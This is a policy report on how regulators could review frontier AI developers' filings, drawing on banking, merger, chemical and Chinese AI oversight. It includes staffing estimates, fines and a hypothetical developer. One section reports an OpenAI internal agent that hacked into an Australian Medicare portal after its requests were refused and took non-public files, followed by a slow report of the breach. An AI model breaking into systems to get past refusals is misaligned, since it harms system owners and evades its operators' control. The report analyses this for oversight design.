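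Accounting researchers have studied the letters that SEC reviewers send to companies. Johnston and Petacchi (2017) found that share prices responded more strongly to a company's earnings after a review, which suggests that investors had better information. However, Cunningham and colleagues (2020) found that companies that received a letter relied less on accounting estimates to improve their profits and more on business decisions, such as cutting spending to make one quarter look better. A developer that knows which safety tests officials ask about might likewise cut corners elsewhere.

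SEC reviewers have advantages that reviewers of AI filings lack. Accountants follow detailed common rules, and an outside auditor has already signed the figures. A company can also restate its accounts years later, but Larkmoor's training run lasts 150 days, so a review every three years could easily miss it.

### Two million reports from banks

US banks must file a report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, on transactions of $5,000 or more that they find suspicious. Fretto (2019), in *SAR Quality*, puts the number of these suspicious activity reports at more than 2.1 million in 2018, or over 8,000 per working day.

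No law-enforcement agency could investigate that many, and the system does not depend on anyone doing so. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *The Universal Suspicious Activity Report and Electronic Filing Have Helped Data Quality* (2018) describes one of FinCEN's critical functions as collecting, maintaining and disseminating the data, which FinCEN and law enforcement use to identify trends. This work is closer to maintaining a database than to reviewing filings.

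The banks do much of the sorting before they file. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, found that participants reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4 per cent of these reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. For the much simpler reports that banks file on large cash transactions, the average was 0.44 per cent.

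Investigators or analysts may have read some of the other 96 per cent of reports. The survey counted how often an investigator contacted the bank, and an investigator who finds everything she needs in a report has no reason to call. A bank would also hear nothing about a report that an analyst read and dismissed. The institute's members also have an interest in a low figure because they would like to file less, and only some of them recorded it.

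Official audits only partly show whether reports get read. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* found that the Treasury and some law-enforcement agencies measured things like how many reports led to investigations. But they did not consistently share the results, and GAO recommended regular feedback. A bank that never hears which reports were useful has little to help it improve the next one, and is probably safest filing whenever in doubt.

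The best defence of this system is that a report can be valuable years after it arrives. An investigator who searches for a suspect's name may find reports from three banks, each of which saw only part of the scheme. Law-enforcement agencies seem to value the stored reports. Doubling the dollar thresholds would have cut suspicious activity reports by 21 per cent in 2018, and the agencies told GAO they were generally concerned about losing reports.

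The work of preparing reports falls on the filers. In the Bank Policy Institute's *BPI Survey Finds FinCEN Significantly Underestimates SAR Filing Demands* (2024), banks claim to spend 21.41 hours on each suspicious activity report (SAR), while FinCEN estimated 1.98 hours. The higher figure comes from people who want the burden reduced, but a tenfold gap is still a reason not to put too much weight on official estimates of filing time, including the 5,000 hours a year that BIS gave for its AI rule.

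A searchable archive would help less with frontier AI filings than it does with bank reports. The bank archive is useful because it contains millions of names, and an investigator doesn't know in advance which ones are connected. With 15 AI developers, an official already knows whose file to open. An archive might help more with incident reports, for example if four companies found the same flaw in a test environment and none knew about the others.

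Banks also report on their customers, whereas an AI developer reports on itself and has more reason to leave out embarrassing details. The closest AI equivalent of a bank is a cloud provider. If cloud providers had to report their large customers, a later search of the reports could expose a split purchase like Tarnbrook's, even if nobody had read them when they were filed.

### Mergers: a month's wait and a few hard questions

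Companies planning a large merger must notify both the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ), pay a fee that depends on the size of the deal, and usually wait 30 days before completing it. Congress created this waiting period in 1976. Until then, companies often completed harmful mergers before the government had properly reviewed them, and courts were reluctant to break up a merged company.

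The FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* covers 2,006 reported transactions. The agencies had no authority to investigate 62 of these in depth. Of the other 1,944, they opened an initial investigation into 9.7 per cent and sent a "second request", a demand for much more information, in 41 cases (2.1 per cent). They took action against 18 deals that year, 16 of which the companies had reported under the Act. Five went to court, five ended in settlements, and the companies abandoned four and restructured four.

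The second request works well partly because the companies can't complete the deal until they have substantially complied and a further period, normally 30 days, has passed. A slow or evasive answer therefore mostly hurts them. A developer in California, by contrast, can keep working even if it doesn't explain itself.

For the other deals, the waiting period ran out. A&O Shearman's *Filing volumes stabilize and consent decrees return* calculates that 90.3 per cent of reportable deals passed without even a preliminary investigation. Agency staff probably still read at least some of those filings. Both agencies review filings to decide which need a closer look, and an experienced lawyer can see quickly that two companies sell nothing in common. Companies can also ask the agencies to end the wait early. The agencies agreed in 265 of 911 cases in 2025, which they could hardly have done without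 opening the files. But the law doesn't require a written finding on every deal, so outsiders can't tell whether the agencies considered and dismissed a particular deal or didn't get to it in time.

The agencies seem to concentrate on the biggest cases. They investigated 10 of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion, but only 13 of the 286 worth between $150 million and $200 million. It is harder to tell how well they handle a sudden rise in filings. Between 2020 and 2021 the number of transactions more than doubled, from 1,637 to 3,520, while second requests rose only from 48 to 66. The additional deals may have been mostly harmless, or the staff may have been unable to take on more investigations.

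The agencies also look for companies that failed to file. They follow the news and the trade press, and competitors, customers and suppliers tell them about deals. The penalty can reach $53,088 a day, but the agencies generally don't seek it from a first offender who failed to file by mistake and promptly corrects the mistake. They received 31 late corrective filings in 2025. They are tougher on deception. In a case still in court, the Justice Department has accused the investment firm KKR of altering and withholding documents, and says the maximum penalty exceeds $650 million.

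In February 2025 the agencies introduced a longer merger form so that they could spot problems within the first 30 days. A federal court in Texas struck it down a year later. While the appeal continues, the agencies accept the previous form, which is nearly 50 years old and, in their view, insufficient for modern mergers. An AI regulator that relied on a general power to collect information could lose its most useful questions in the same way, which is a reason to write at least the main categories of information into the law.

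Under a similar rule for training runs, Larkmoor's filing on 2 March would start a 30-day standstill ending on 1 April, the day it planned to begin, so the wait would cost it almost nothing. A second request would be expensive because it would extend the standstill. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, 60,000 rented chips cost $2.9 million a day whether or not Larkmoor can use them for the run.

The comparison with mergers is weaker for a model that already exists. Two companies waiting to merge stay separate, so the harm the government fears can't happen yet, whereas a developer's staff can use a finished model while they wait to release it. Antitrust officials can also draw on decades of court decisions and on customers who know both companies and are willing to complain. Hardly anyone outside Larkmoor would know enough about an unreleased model to complain about it.

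### New chemicals: what happens when silence no longer counts

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must generally notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical. Until 2016, the company could start production after 90 days unless the EPA found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. The EPA estimated that it made formal determinations on about 20 per cent of submissions under those rules, according to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023).

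Congress reversed the default in June 2016. The EPA must now decide on the risk of each chemical before anyone may manufacture it. The 90-day limit remains, but if the EPA misses it, the company has to keep waiting.

The EPA has missed its 90-day deadline most of the time. It met the deadline for 7 per cent of the reviews it completed in 2017, 3 per cent in 2018, 14 per cent in 2019 and 0 per cent in the first months of 2022. Nine out of ten reviews completed in those months took more than 180 days.

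These reviews changed what companies could do. From June 2016 to May 2022, the EPA completed 1,201 reviews of ordinary new chemicals (the sum of GAO's yearly figures). It allowed 533 chemicals without restrictions and 655, more than half, with them. It held back the other 13 until the company produced more information, and banned none outright. Nobody can say how many would have been restricted under the old rules, but the EPA would have made no formal determination on most of them.

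The yearly figures also suggest that requiring an agency to make decisions doesn't make its standards consistent. The EPA attached restrictions to 86 per cent of the chemicals it decided on in 2017 and to 18 per cent in 2019. The chemicals probably didn't become that much safer in two years, so the agency's approach must have changed.

The EPA blames the delays mainly on a lack of money and staff, since its appropriations for this work stayed roughly level for six years after Congress enlarged the job. GAO thinks poor planning contributed. For example, starting in fiscal year 2022, Congress allowed the EPA office to hire up to 25 specialists outside the normal civil-service rules, but the office hired none that year because it was still completing the administrative steps.

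Incomplete filings also slow the work down. In Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA’s New Chemicals Review Process*, Bennett, of the environmental group PEER, says that only 36 scientists handle the submissions, and that for some chemicals they get a name and the abstract of a single industry study. If so, they must spend part of the 90-day review period finding out what the company should have told them at the start.

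Sixteen of the 19 manufacturers that GAO interviewed had experienced delays in EPA's reviews of new chemicals, according to National Law Review, though GAO interviewed too few companies to represent the whole industry. GAO's *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety if Better Managed* warns that the delays may give existing chemicals an advantage over new ones that could be safer. The backlog persisted into early 2026, when the American Chemistry Council, an industry group that tracks it, counted 446 chemicals under review, of which 409 had waited more than 90 days and 307 at least a year.

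All this comes from a fairly modest number of filings, recently about 500 a year that the EPA must review within 90 days, plus applications for exemptions. The EPA has done far better with new microbes, which companies report on a separate form. In each full year it completed between 13 and 40 of these reviews, at least 73 per cent of them on time. The small numbers may have helped, but the microbes may also have been easier to judge, since the EPA allowed all but one of them without restrictions. An AI regulator would also have few filings to review, but they would probably be harder to judge.

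If Larkmoor needed a decision of this kind before it could train, the answer to its March filing would be due on 31 May. At the EPA's speed in early 2022, Larkmoor would probably still be waiting on 28 August, when it had planned to finish. Its competitors would have a strong argument for abolishing the law. The American AI Security Act avoids this problem by letting a developer release its model if the government misses the deadline, but Congress abandoned that rule in chemical regulation.

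A drug molecule also stays the same after approval, while a developer may retrain a model or connect it to new tools a month later. Requiring a new decision after each change would multiply the filings, but without that requirement officials' findings would describe a system that no longer exists.

### AI services in China

China makes companies wait for officials before they launch some AI products. Its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities, mainly the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

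A technical standard from February 2024 sets out how companies should first test their own services. They draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse no more than 5 per cent of the harmless questions in another set, presumably so that a chatbot can't pass by refusing everything. Officials then do their own testing. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that staff from the regulator's local offices were putting batches of questions to companies' models, many about politically sensitive subjects.

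The regulator announced that 302 services had registered by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year. It does not appear to have published how many it turned down, how long the tests took or how many people carried them out, so there is no way to calculate its refusal rate or workload.

This is the only one of the five systems in which officials routinely examine the product itself as well as the company's account of it, so companies can't explain away a bad answer that an official has seen. But the tests deal mostly with what a chatbot says to the public, and political control is one of their main purposes. A model could pass them and still be good at hacking. The measures also exempt organisations that don't offer a service to the public, so a company could train a very large model and use it in-house without registering it under these rules.

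### What gets a filing read

The systems differ most in what happens if no official does anything.

| System | Volume | Must officials decide on each filing? | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts before section 408 | 14,600 annual reports in 2001 | No | The company carries on |
| Company accounts since 2002 | All listed companies | No, but they must review each company every three years | The company carries on, and the SEC breaks the law |
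| Suspicious activity reports | 2.1 million in 2018 | No | The report stays in the database |
| Mergers | 2,006 in fiscal year 2025 | No | The deal can go ahead, usually after 30 days |
| New chemicals before 2016 | Not comparable | No | Production can start after 90 days |
| New chemicals since 2016 | About 500 a year, including microbes | Yes | The company waits |
| AI services in China | 238 registered in 2024 | Yes | The company waits |

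A filer who is waiting on officials has a reason to call and ask about the delay, which nobody does about an annual report. This may be the simplest explanation for why officials look at merger filings and new chemicals. But they can look at a filing without fully reviewing it. Enron kept filing paperwork for sales of securities until June 2001. SEC staff screened those filings because the sales needed their approval, but gave none of them a full or financial review after 1992.

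The merger system comes closest to what an AI regulator would want. Officials don't have to write a decision on each filing, but if they ignore one for a month, they lose their best chance to stop a bad deal. They also have enough power to make early review worthwhile. Cal OES reviewers have no such deadline for reading risk summaries and no such power to act on problems they find, and nothing happens to the office if a summary goes unread.

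The number of AI reports would not excuse a failure to read them. Fifteen developers filing four times a year would send 60 reports a year, fewer than FinCEN receives in ten minutes of a working day. An office with no engineers could still struggle to review 60 technical reports, but it would have trouble with even six because it would lack the expertise.

Legislators could also keep the deadline but drop the standstill. Officials would have to record a conclusion on Larkmoor's filing within 30 days, but Larkmoor could start training at any time. No chips would sit idle, and a slow office couldn't hold up the industry as the EPA has. But Larkmoor would no longer have a reason to call the office about a late review. Someone else would have to notice the missed deadline, so the office would need to publish annual figures like those De Mooy wants for model testing. The SEC did not keep count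 of how many annual reports its staff had screened.

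## How many reviewers would it take, and with what skills?

Nobody has published a complete list of the models above the legal thresholds, because many developers don't disclose their training compute. Epoch AI has probably come closest. By mid-2025 it had identified 33 models from 12 developers that were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It estimated that only two of them, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were above 10²⁶. It also listed 22 models that it thought were below 10²⁵ but couldn't rule out.

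Some of these estimates are rough. When a developer had published too little, Epoch AI often worked backwards from the model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative and gives a range that starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so only one model may have exceeded 10²⁶.

Few companies train at that scale. Brookings estimates that five to eight companies fall under California's SB 53, but it also says no current model exceeds 10²⁶ operations, which conflicts with Epoch AI's figures.

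### Forecasts to 2028

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models developers will release above each threshold. They assumed that the computing power used for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that 40 per cent of it would go to training released models, falling to 30 per cent from 2027. They then divided this training compute between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median running totals, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

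| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts a similar number, about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one.

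The forecast for 10²⁵ has held up so far, since Epoch AI's count of 33 in mid-2025 was already within the range for the end of that year. The 10²⁶ forecast is much harder to check. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. It also estimated that frontier training compute was growing roughly fivefold a year. Starting from Grok-3 in February 2025, that rate would have produced a run of about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year later. A regulator that received filings would know whether growth in the largest runs has slowed or developers have stopped publishing enough for outsiders to notice it.

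The number of filings could differ from both forecasts. Kumar and Manning count Chinese models that their developers may never offer in the US or Europe, but leave out models that one company builds by modifying another's. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 from V3, but a regulator might want a report on each.

Staffing needs depend more on the number of new models each year than on the running total. Subtracting each year's median total from the next year's gives 17 new models above 10²⁶ in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. A threshold that moved with the frontier would keep the workload steadier. If it covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, Kumar and Manning's median would stay at about 15 new models a year.

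### A worked estimate

Suppose 12 developers each send an authority a risk summary every quarter and two incident reports a year, and together send 20 model reports. The numbers in the next two tables are illustrative, apart from one forecast.

| Work | Number a year | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk summaries | 48 | 20 | 960 |
| Incident reports | 24 | 30 | 720 |
| Model reports | 20 | 120 | 2,400 |
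| **All reading** | 92 | | 4,080 |
| Independent tests of models | 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| **Reading and testing** | | | 24,080 |

The hours for each filing include comparing it with earlier ones, sending questions and recording a conclusion. If a full-time reviewer has 1,500 working hours a year after leave, training and meetings, reviewing the filings would take 2.7 people. Testing every model as well would raise the total to about 16.

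The Environmental Protection Agency's staffing suggests that the reading estimate may be too low. The agency reportedly has 36 scientists to review about 500 new chemicals a year, and it still runs late. At that ratio, 92 AI filings would take between six and seven people.

Changing what companies have to report can change the answer a great deal.

| Change to the first estimate | Reading hours | Reviewers for reading | Reviewers with testing |
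|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,080 | 2.7 | 16 |
| Threshold of 10²⁵: 20 developers, 40 incident reports, 48 new models | 8,560 | 5.7 | 38 |
| 600 reports of near misses, at 3 hours each | 5,880 | 3.9 | 17 |
| Full reports on another 120 models used only inside companies | 18,480 | 12.3 | 106 |

The 48 new models in the second row are Kumar and Manning's median increase for 2028. The near misses add little work only because each gets a quick, three-hour look. If each got 30 hours, as an incident report does, the near misses alone would require 12 reviewers. Internal models add the most work, since a developer may use many versions in-house for each one it sells. An authority could reasonably ask for a short form on every internal model and a full report only when a version is much more capable than the last.

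An office staffed for the annual average would also fall behind in busy months. The 20 tests need 13 testers, who together have about 1,600 hours a month. If three companies submit models in the same month, the tests would take 3,000 hours, or nearly two months. Meeting a 30-day deadline would take 24 testers, some of whom would have less to do in quiet months.

This matters most if a late review counts as permission. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law would require the US government's testing centre to evaluate the most capable models before release, but would let a developer go ahead if the centre ran out of time. Khan (2026) examines the blueprint closely in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. She objects that the requirement would be weakest when the centre was busiest, and suggests giving the centre a limited extension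 instead.

### What the reviewers need to know

Three people could get through the reading under present thresholds, but three people are unlikely to understand all of it. Larkmoor's one-page filing alone would need at least five kinds of expertise:

- **Training.** An engineer who has run large training jobs would know whether 40 per cent utilisation is plausible and what to look for in the logs.
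- **Evaluation.** Someone who has tested models would ask whether Larkmoor's two teams could have got a better score in their 300 hours with better tools.
- **Security.** A specialist would want to know how 41 employees came to have permission to copy the weights, and what the outside testers tried in January.
- **Biology.** A virologist could say whether the 38 tasks the model completed were the difficult ones.
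- **Law.** A lawyer would decide whether the near miss of 9 February was reportable and draft questions that Larkmoor couldn't avoid.

The legal work is harder than it looks. Khan points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later nobody had settled which incidents companies must report.

An office with one person for each of the five skills would have almost twice the staff its workload requires, but a single resignation would leave it unable to judge part of a filing. Having two people for each skill would take ten staff. An office that only reads filings is therefore likely to have more trouble finding the right experts than finding enough hours. If it also has to test many models, hours become the main problem.

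Even a skilled reviewer may have no accepted standard to apply. Khan notes that no agreed way exists to measure loss of control, or progress towards AI systems that improve themselves. Two competent reviewers could read the same evidence and disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate.

### Pay, clearances and the revolving door

Most people with recent experience of frontier training work for the companies that would file the reports. Khan thinks a credible evaluator has to hire some of them. Special hiring powers, like those the US government used for its semiconductor programme, let an office recruit faster, but in her view they don't close the pay gap with industry.

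Closing the pay gap would be cheap by the industry's standards. If 16 reviewers cost $1 million each, the total would be $16 million a year, less than Larkmoor spends on rented chips in six days. Public pay rules are a more likely obstacle, along with the awkwardness of paying a reviewer several times as much as the head of the agency.

Security clearances slow recruitment further. A reviewer without one can't compare a company's virology or hacking results with classified intelligence. Khan adds that agencies lack working arrangements for sharing this material with a testing office in the Commerce Department, so a cleared reviewer might still not receive it.

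Staff who come from a laboratory may also go back to one, and a regulator who hopes to join Larkmoor next year has a reason not to annoy it. The author notes in Ziosi and others' Carnegie report on SB 53 show how small the field is. Besides the author who moved to Cal OES, one now works at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group works at OpenAI. None of this suggests that they wrote anything to please a future employer.

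Khan recommends rules on conflicts of interest, including a waiting period before a reviewer can join a company. But an engineer who can't return to the industry for two years may decide not to leave it. A government could pay reviewers during the waiting period, which would add to the budget but make the job easier to accept.

### The US centre and the UK institute

The US testing centre, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The British budget would then be roughly $80 million.

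At an assumed $300,000 a person, including overheads, CAISSI's $10 million budget would pay for 33 people and the British office's $80 million for about 270, if neither spent money on anything else. The 16 reviewers in the first estimate would cost $4.8 million, almost half of CAISSI's budget. The 106 needed to test internal models would cost $32 million, far more than CAISSI has but well within the British budget.

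Neither CAISI nor the UK's AI Security Institute is set up to review filings. CAISI tests models that companies provide voluntarily, and no UK law requires frontier developers to report to the institute.

CAISI has also struggled to keep its leaders. According to ABC News, the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, July 2026). Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, has been acting director since.

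In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some people quoted by ABC News feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought the move could bring the centre more influence and money. For an office this small, losing three senior people from daily work could matter as much as who they report to.

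The centre could get more money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to establish the centre in law and authorise funding, though Congress would still have to provide the money. Khan reads the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as implying about $100 million a year, ten times the present budget. Even with that budget, she expects the main constraints to be expert staff and classified computing facilities, because testing a model takes much less computing power than training it.

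### Ways to stretch a small team

The simplest way to fund the office would be to charge developers. The $4.8 million for 16 reviewers comes to $400,000 for each of 12 companies, an amount Larkmoor spends on chips in less than four hours. But an office funded by a dozen companies has a reason to keep them happy, and it loses income whenever one drops below the threshold. Legislators could avoid both problems by collecting the fees centrally and setting the office's budget separately.

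California, New York and Illinois could pool their reviewers, since their definitions of an incident match. One team of ten could cover every skill, while three separate teams would compete for the same few virologists. The main difficulty is confidentiality, because a joint team would need each legislature's permission to share filings. There would also be no reviewers in another state to catch the mistake if the team misread a filing.

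Examiners who work inside the companies would see things that no filing contains. ARI proposes a standing oversight team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. An examiner at Larkmoor could look at the job logs the same afternoon instead of waiting weeks for a letter. But two examiners at each of 12 companies would be 24 people, which is more than the first estimate for all reviewers. After a year in the same building, they may also start to see problems as the company's staff do. Moving examiners between companies would help, though each would have to learn new systems.

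Recent bills most often propose private auditors, the option on which Khan and ARI differ most. Khan argues that governments normally accredit outside assessors because there is too much work for officials to do themselves, as with the security of cloud services sold to US agencies. She thinks that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessors could start sooner and be more independent than auditors the companies choose and pay. ARI expects the government to need private help eventually, and expects the limit to be "one of volume, not competence".

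Their disagreement is mostly about timing. ARI accepts that no healthy market of auditors exists yet, so in its plan officials do all the examinations at first. Later, an accredited auditor chosen by the company would examine each area of risk alongside them. In the last phase, two auditors, one chosen by the company and the other by the government, would do most of the examinations, but officials would always do some. Khan also calls a mixture of officials and auditors reasonable if the volume grows. On the figures above, 16 reviewers are too few to justify building a new profession, while 106 might be enough. Auditors would still recruit from the same small pool of experts, though they could offer higher pay.

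The companies could also set up a body of their own. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, may let industry leaders form a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could hire at industry salaries and would understand the technology. However, its few members would be judging one another, and each would know that a company it criticised might later review its own model.

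AI software could help sort the filings by multiplying chip counts by dates, comparing each filing with the previous one and listing unanswered questions. If it halved the reading time in the first estimate, it would save 2,040 hours, or 1.4 reviewers, but none of the 20,000 hours of testing. But a developer could learn what wording the software treats as harmless and write its reports accordingly. The software might also run on a model made by one of the filers, so the office would need a copy that it controlled. With 92 filings a year, an official can read every one regardless of how the software ranks it. Sorting would save more time on the 600 near misses, as long as someone also read a random sample of the lowest-ranked ones.

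## What makes a report change what a company or a government does?

An office with enough expert staff can still read every filing and change nothing. Larkmoor's report could change what the company does in four main ways. Officials can stop or restrict the work, punish a false or missing filing, or publish the contents so that others react. Larkmoor's own managers may also learn something while preparing the report. In Australia in 2026, one email from OpenAI led to many changes, though apparently no law required the company to send it.

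### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, Canberra time, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally was researching medical spending and tried a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent hacked in and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's later explanation that the model had found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

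*OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that government systems did not notice the breach. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, during a review of old test runs, but did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later, and the news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after the email.

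| Stage | Days | What could have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | 54 | Monitoring the agents while they worked |
| From the record to the email | 29 | A reporting deadline |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office | 9 | A staffed reporting channel |

A deadline would therefore have affected less than a third of the delay. If the reporting period had started on 12 August, a 15-day limit like California's would have made the report 14 days earlier, and a 72-hour limit like New York's would have made it 26 days earlier. OpenAI could have argued for a later start, because New York's period begins only when the company determines that an incident has occurred.

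Neither state's law would clearly have covered the breach, since it caused no injuries and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. A report to California might not have reached the Australian government, because California's clause on sharing reports doesn't mention foreign governments. A reporting deadline would have helped Australia only if it applied to any unauthorised entry into a system and required the company to tell the victim directly.

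With 26 more days, Services Australia could have fixed a vulnerability that other attackers might have found. The benefit would have been small, because the portal held aggregate statistics. The same delay at a hospital or a power company could have done much more harm.

OpenAI has since become faster at reporting breaches, but there is less evidence that it detects them sooner. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in October that an alarm now goes off if a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* credits this monitoring with letting the company alert New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. But that breach also dated from June, and OpenAI found it only on 29 September, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs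 Over $500K a Day* (2026). The alarm was installed after the breach, so it could not have caught it as it happened.

The government changed more than OpenAI did. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the government set up a taskforce and that the responsible minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected platform. In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review, including one to consider mandatory reporting with a deadline. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it also plans a regulator that can impose financial penalties. Most of this happened after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly announced the breach, so the publicity may have mattered more than the email.

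### Stopping the work or attaching conditions

An authority that can stop a training run or a release doesn't have to persuade anyone. Developers disagree about whether governments should have this power. Khan points out that OpenAI's proposed federal framework would not let the government's testing centre block a release. Eight days after OpenAI published it, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

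Setting a condition on a training run is often more useful than stopping it. If a security expert thought that too many Larkmoor employees had permission to copy the model's weights, she could require the company to cut the number from 41 to 15 before training began. That would cost very little, while each day of delay would cost $2.9 million in rented chips. In US chemical regulation, where a company must wait for a decision, officials have attached restrictions to more than half of the new chemicals they reviewed.

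An authority can also hold a company to a condition in its filing. Larkmoor wrote that it would pause training if its model completed 45 of 60 virology tasks. If the law made that promise binding, a score of 47 would be enough to require a pause. Otherwise, an official would have to show that the model was dangerous while Larkmoor kept training it. The drawback is that Larkmoor would probably set a higher threshold in its next filing, such as 55 tasks.

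The office that receives a report doesn't need to hold these powers. Bommasani and colleagues expect that existing regulators could deal with some of the risks that incident reports reveal, without new powers specific to AI. But someone has to pass the report on in a form the other agency can use. Even after the Prime Minister had discussed the Medicare breach on television, Australian police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to a news story reposted in Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

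The power to stop an activity is useless once the activity is over. For example, the agent had left the Medicare portal weeks before OpenAI knew about it. Advance notices of training runs make this power much more useful than incident reports do, although an incident report can still justify conditions on the next test.

### Fines and the chance of detection

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. That is about $124,000 a minute. The table shows how long a company earning at that rate would need to take in enough revenue to cover the maximum penalty under several laws and one bill.

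| Penalty | Maximum | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a US merger filing | $53,088 a day | 26 seconds for each day |
| Breaking California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| Repeat violation in New York, as announced in 2025 | $3 million | 24 minutes |
| Defying an emergency order under the AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | $20 million a day | 2.7 hours for each day |
| Breaking the EU's rules for general-purpose models | 3 per cent of turnover, or about $2 billion | 11 days |

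The comparison with revenue makes the fines look smaller than they are, because revenue isn't profit. It also overstates the EU's maximum fine, which depends on turnover in the previous financial year. For a fast-growing company, that may be far below current annualised revenue. A $1 million fine is about 17 hours' revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the level at which California's duties for large developers begin.

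A company that cared only about money would hide something whenever the saving exceeded the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. BIS's estimate for a routine quarterly form works out at about 330 hours of work a year for each company, which would cost $66,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. With a $1 million fine, skipping the form would lose the company money on average if the chance of detection were above 6.6 per cent.

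A fine large enough to get forms filled in may be much too small to get a dangerous test result reported. Suppose Larkmoor expects that an honest report would delay its run by 30 days, at a cost of $86 million in idle chips. A $1 million fine would not deter it from hiding the result, even if detection were certain. If Larkmoor had Anthropic's revenue and faced the full EU penalty, hiding the result would lose it money on average once the chance of detection passed about 4.4 per cent. Real companies also worry about lawsuits, lost customers and their reputation, so this calculation probably overstates how often they would lie.

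A large training run is fairly likely to be detected, because cloud providers, chip suppliers and employees all know something about it. Incidents are easier to hide. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems, but Services Australia did not notice the Medicare breach, and OpenAI learned of it only by searching its own records. OpenAI has about 50 petabytes of records to examine, and Bot Mutiny reports that the review costs the company more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, the US government's testing centre would spend its annual budget in 20 days.

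An authority therefore has to rely on developers to search for incidents. A law that punishes only late reporting of known incidents gives them a reason not to search. Legislators could also require developers to keep their logs and search them on a fixed schedule, and fine those that don't. An auditor can check whether a search took place far more easily than whether a developer has hidden an incident.

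After the Medicare breach, the AI researcher Toby Walsh said AI companies are so wealthy that it's "almost impossible to fine them enough" and argued that the people in charge should be criminally liable, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The review recommended that Australia consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that take no reasonable steps to prevent harm their models cause. Executives fear prison more than an eight-minute fine on their company, but that fear may also make them more careful about what they put in writing.

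### Publication

The best-studied example of reporting followed by publication is the US Toxics Release Inventory. A 1986 law requires factories to report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures. The law doesn't limit the releases, but reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999.

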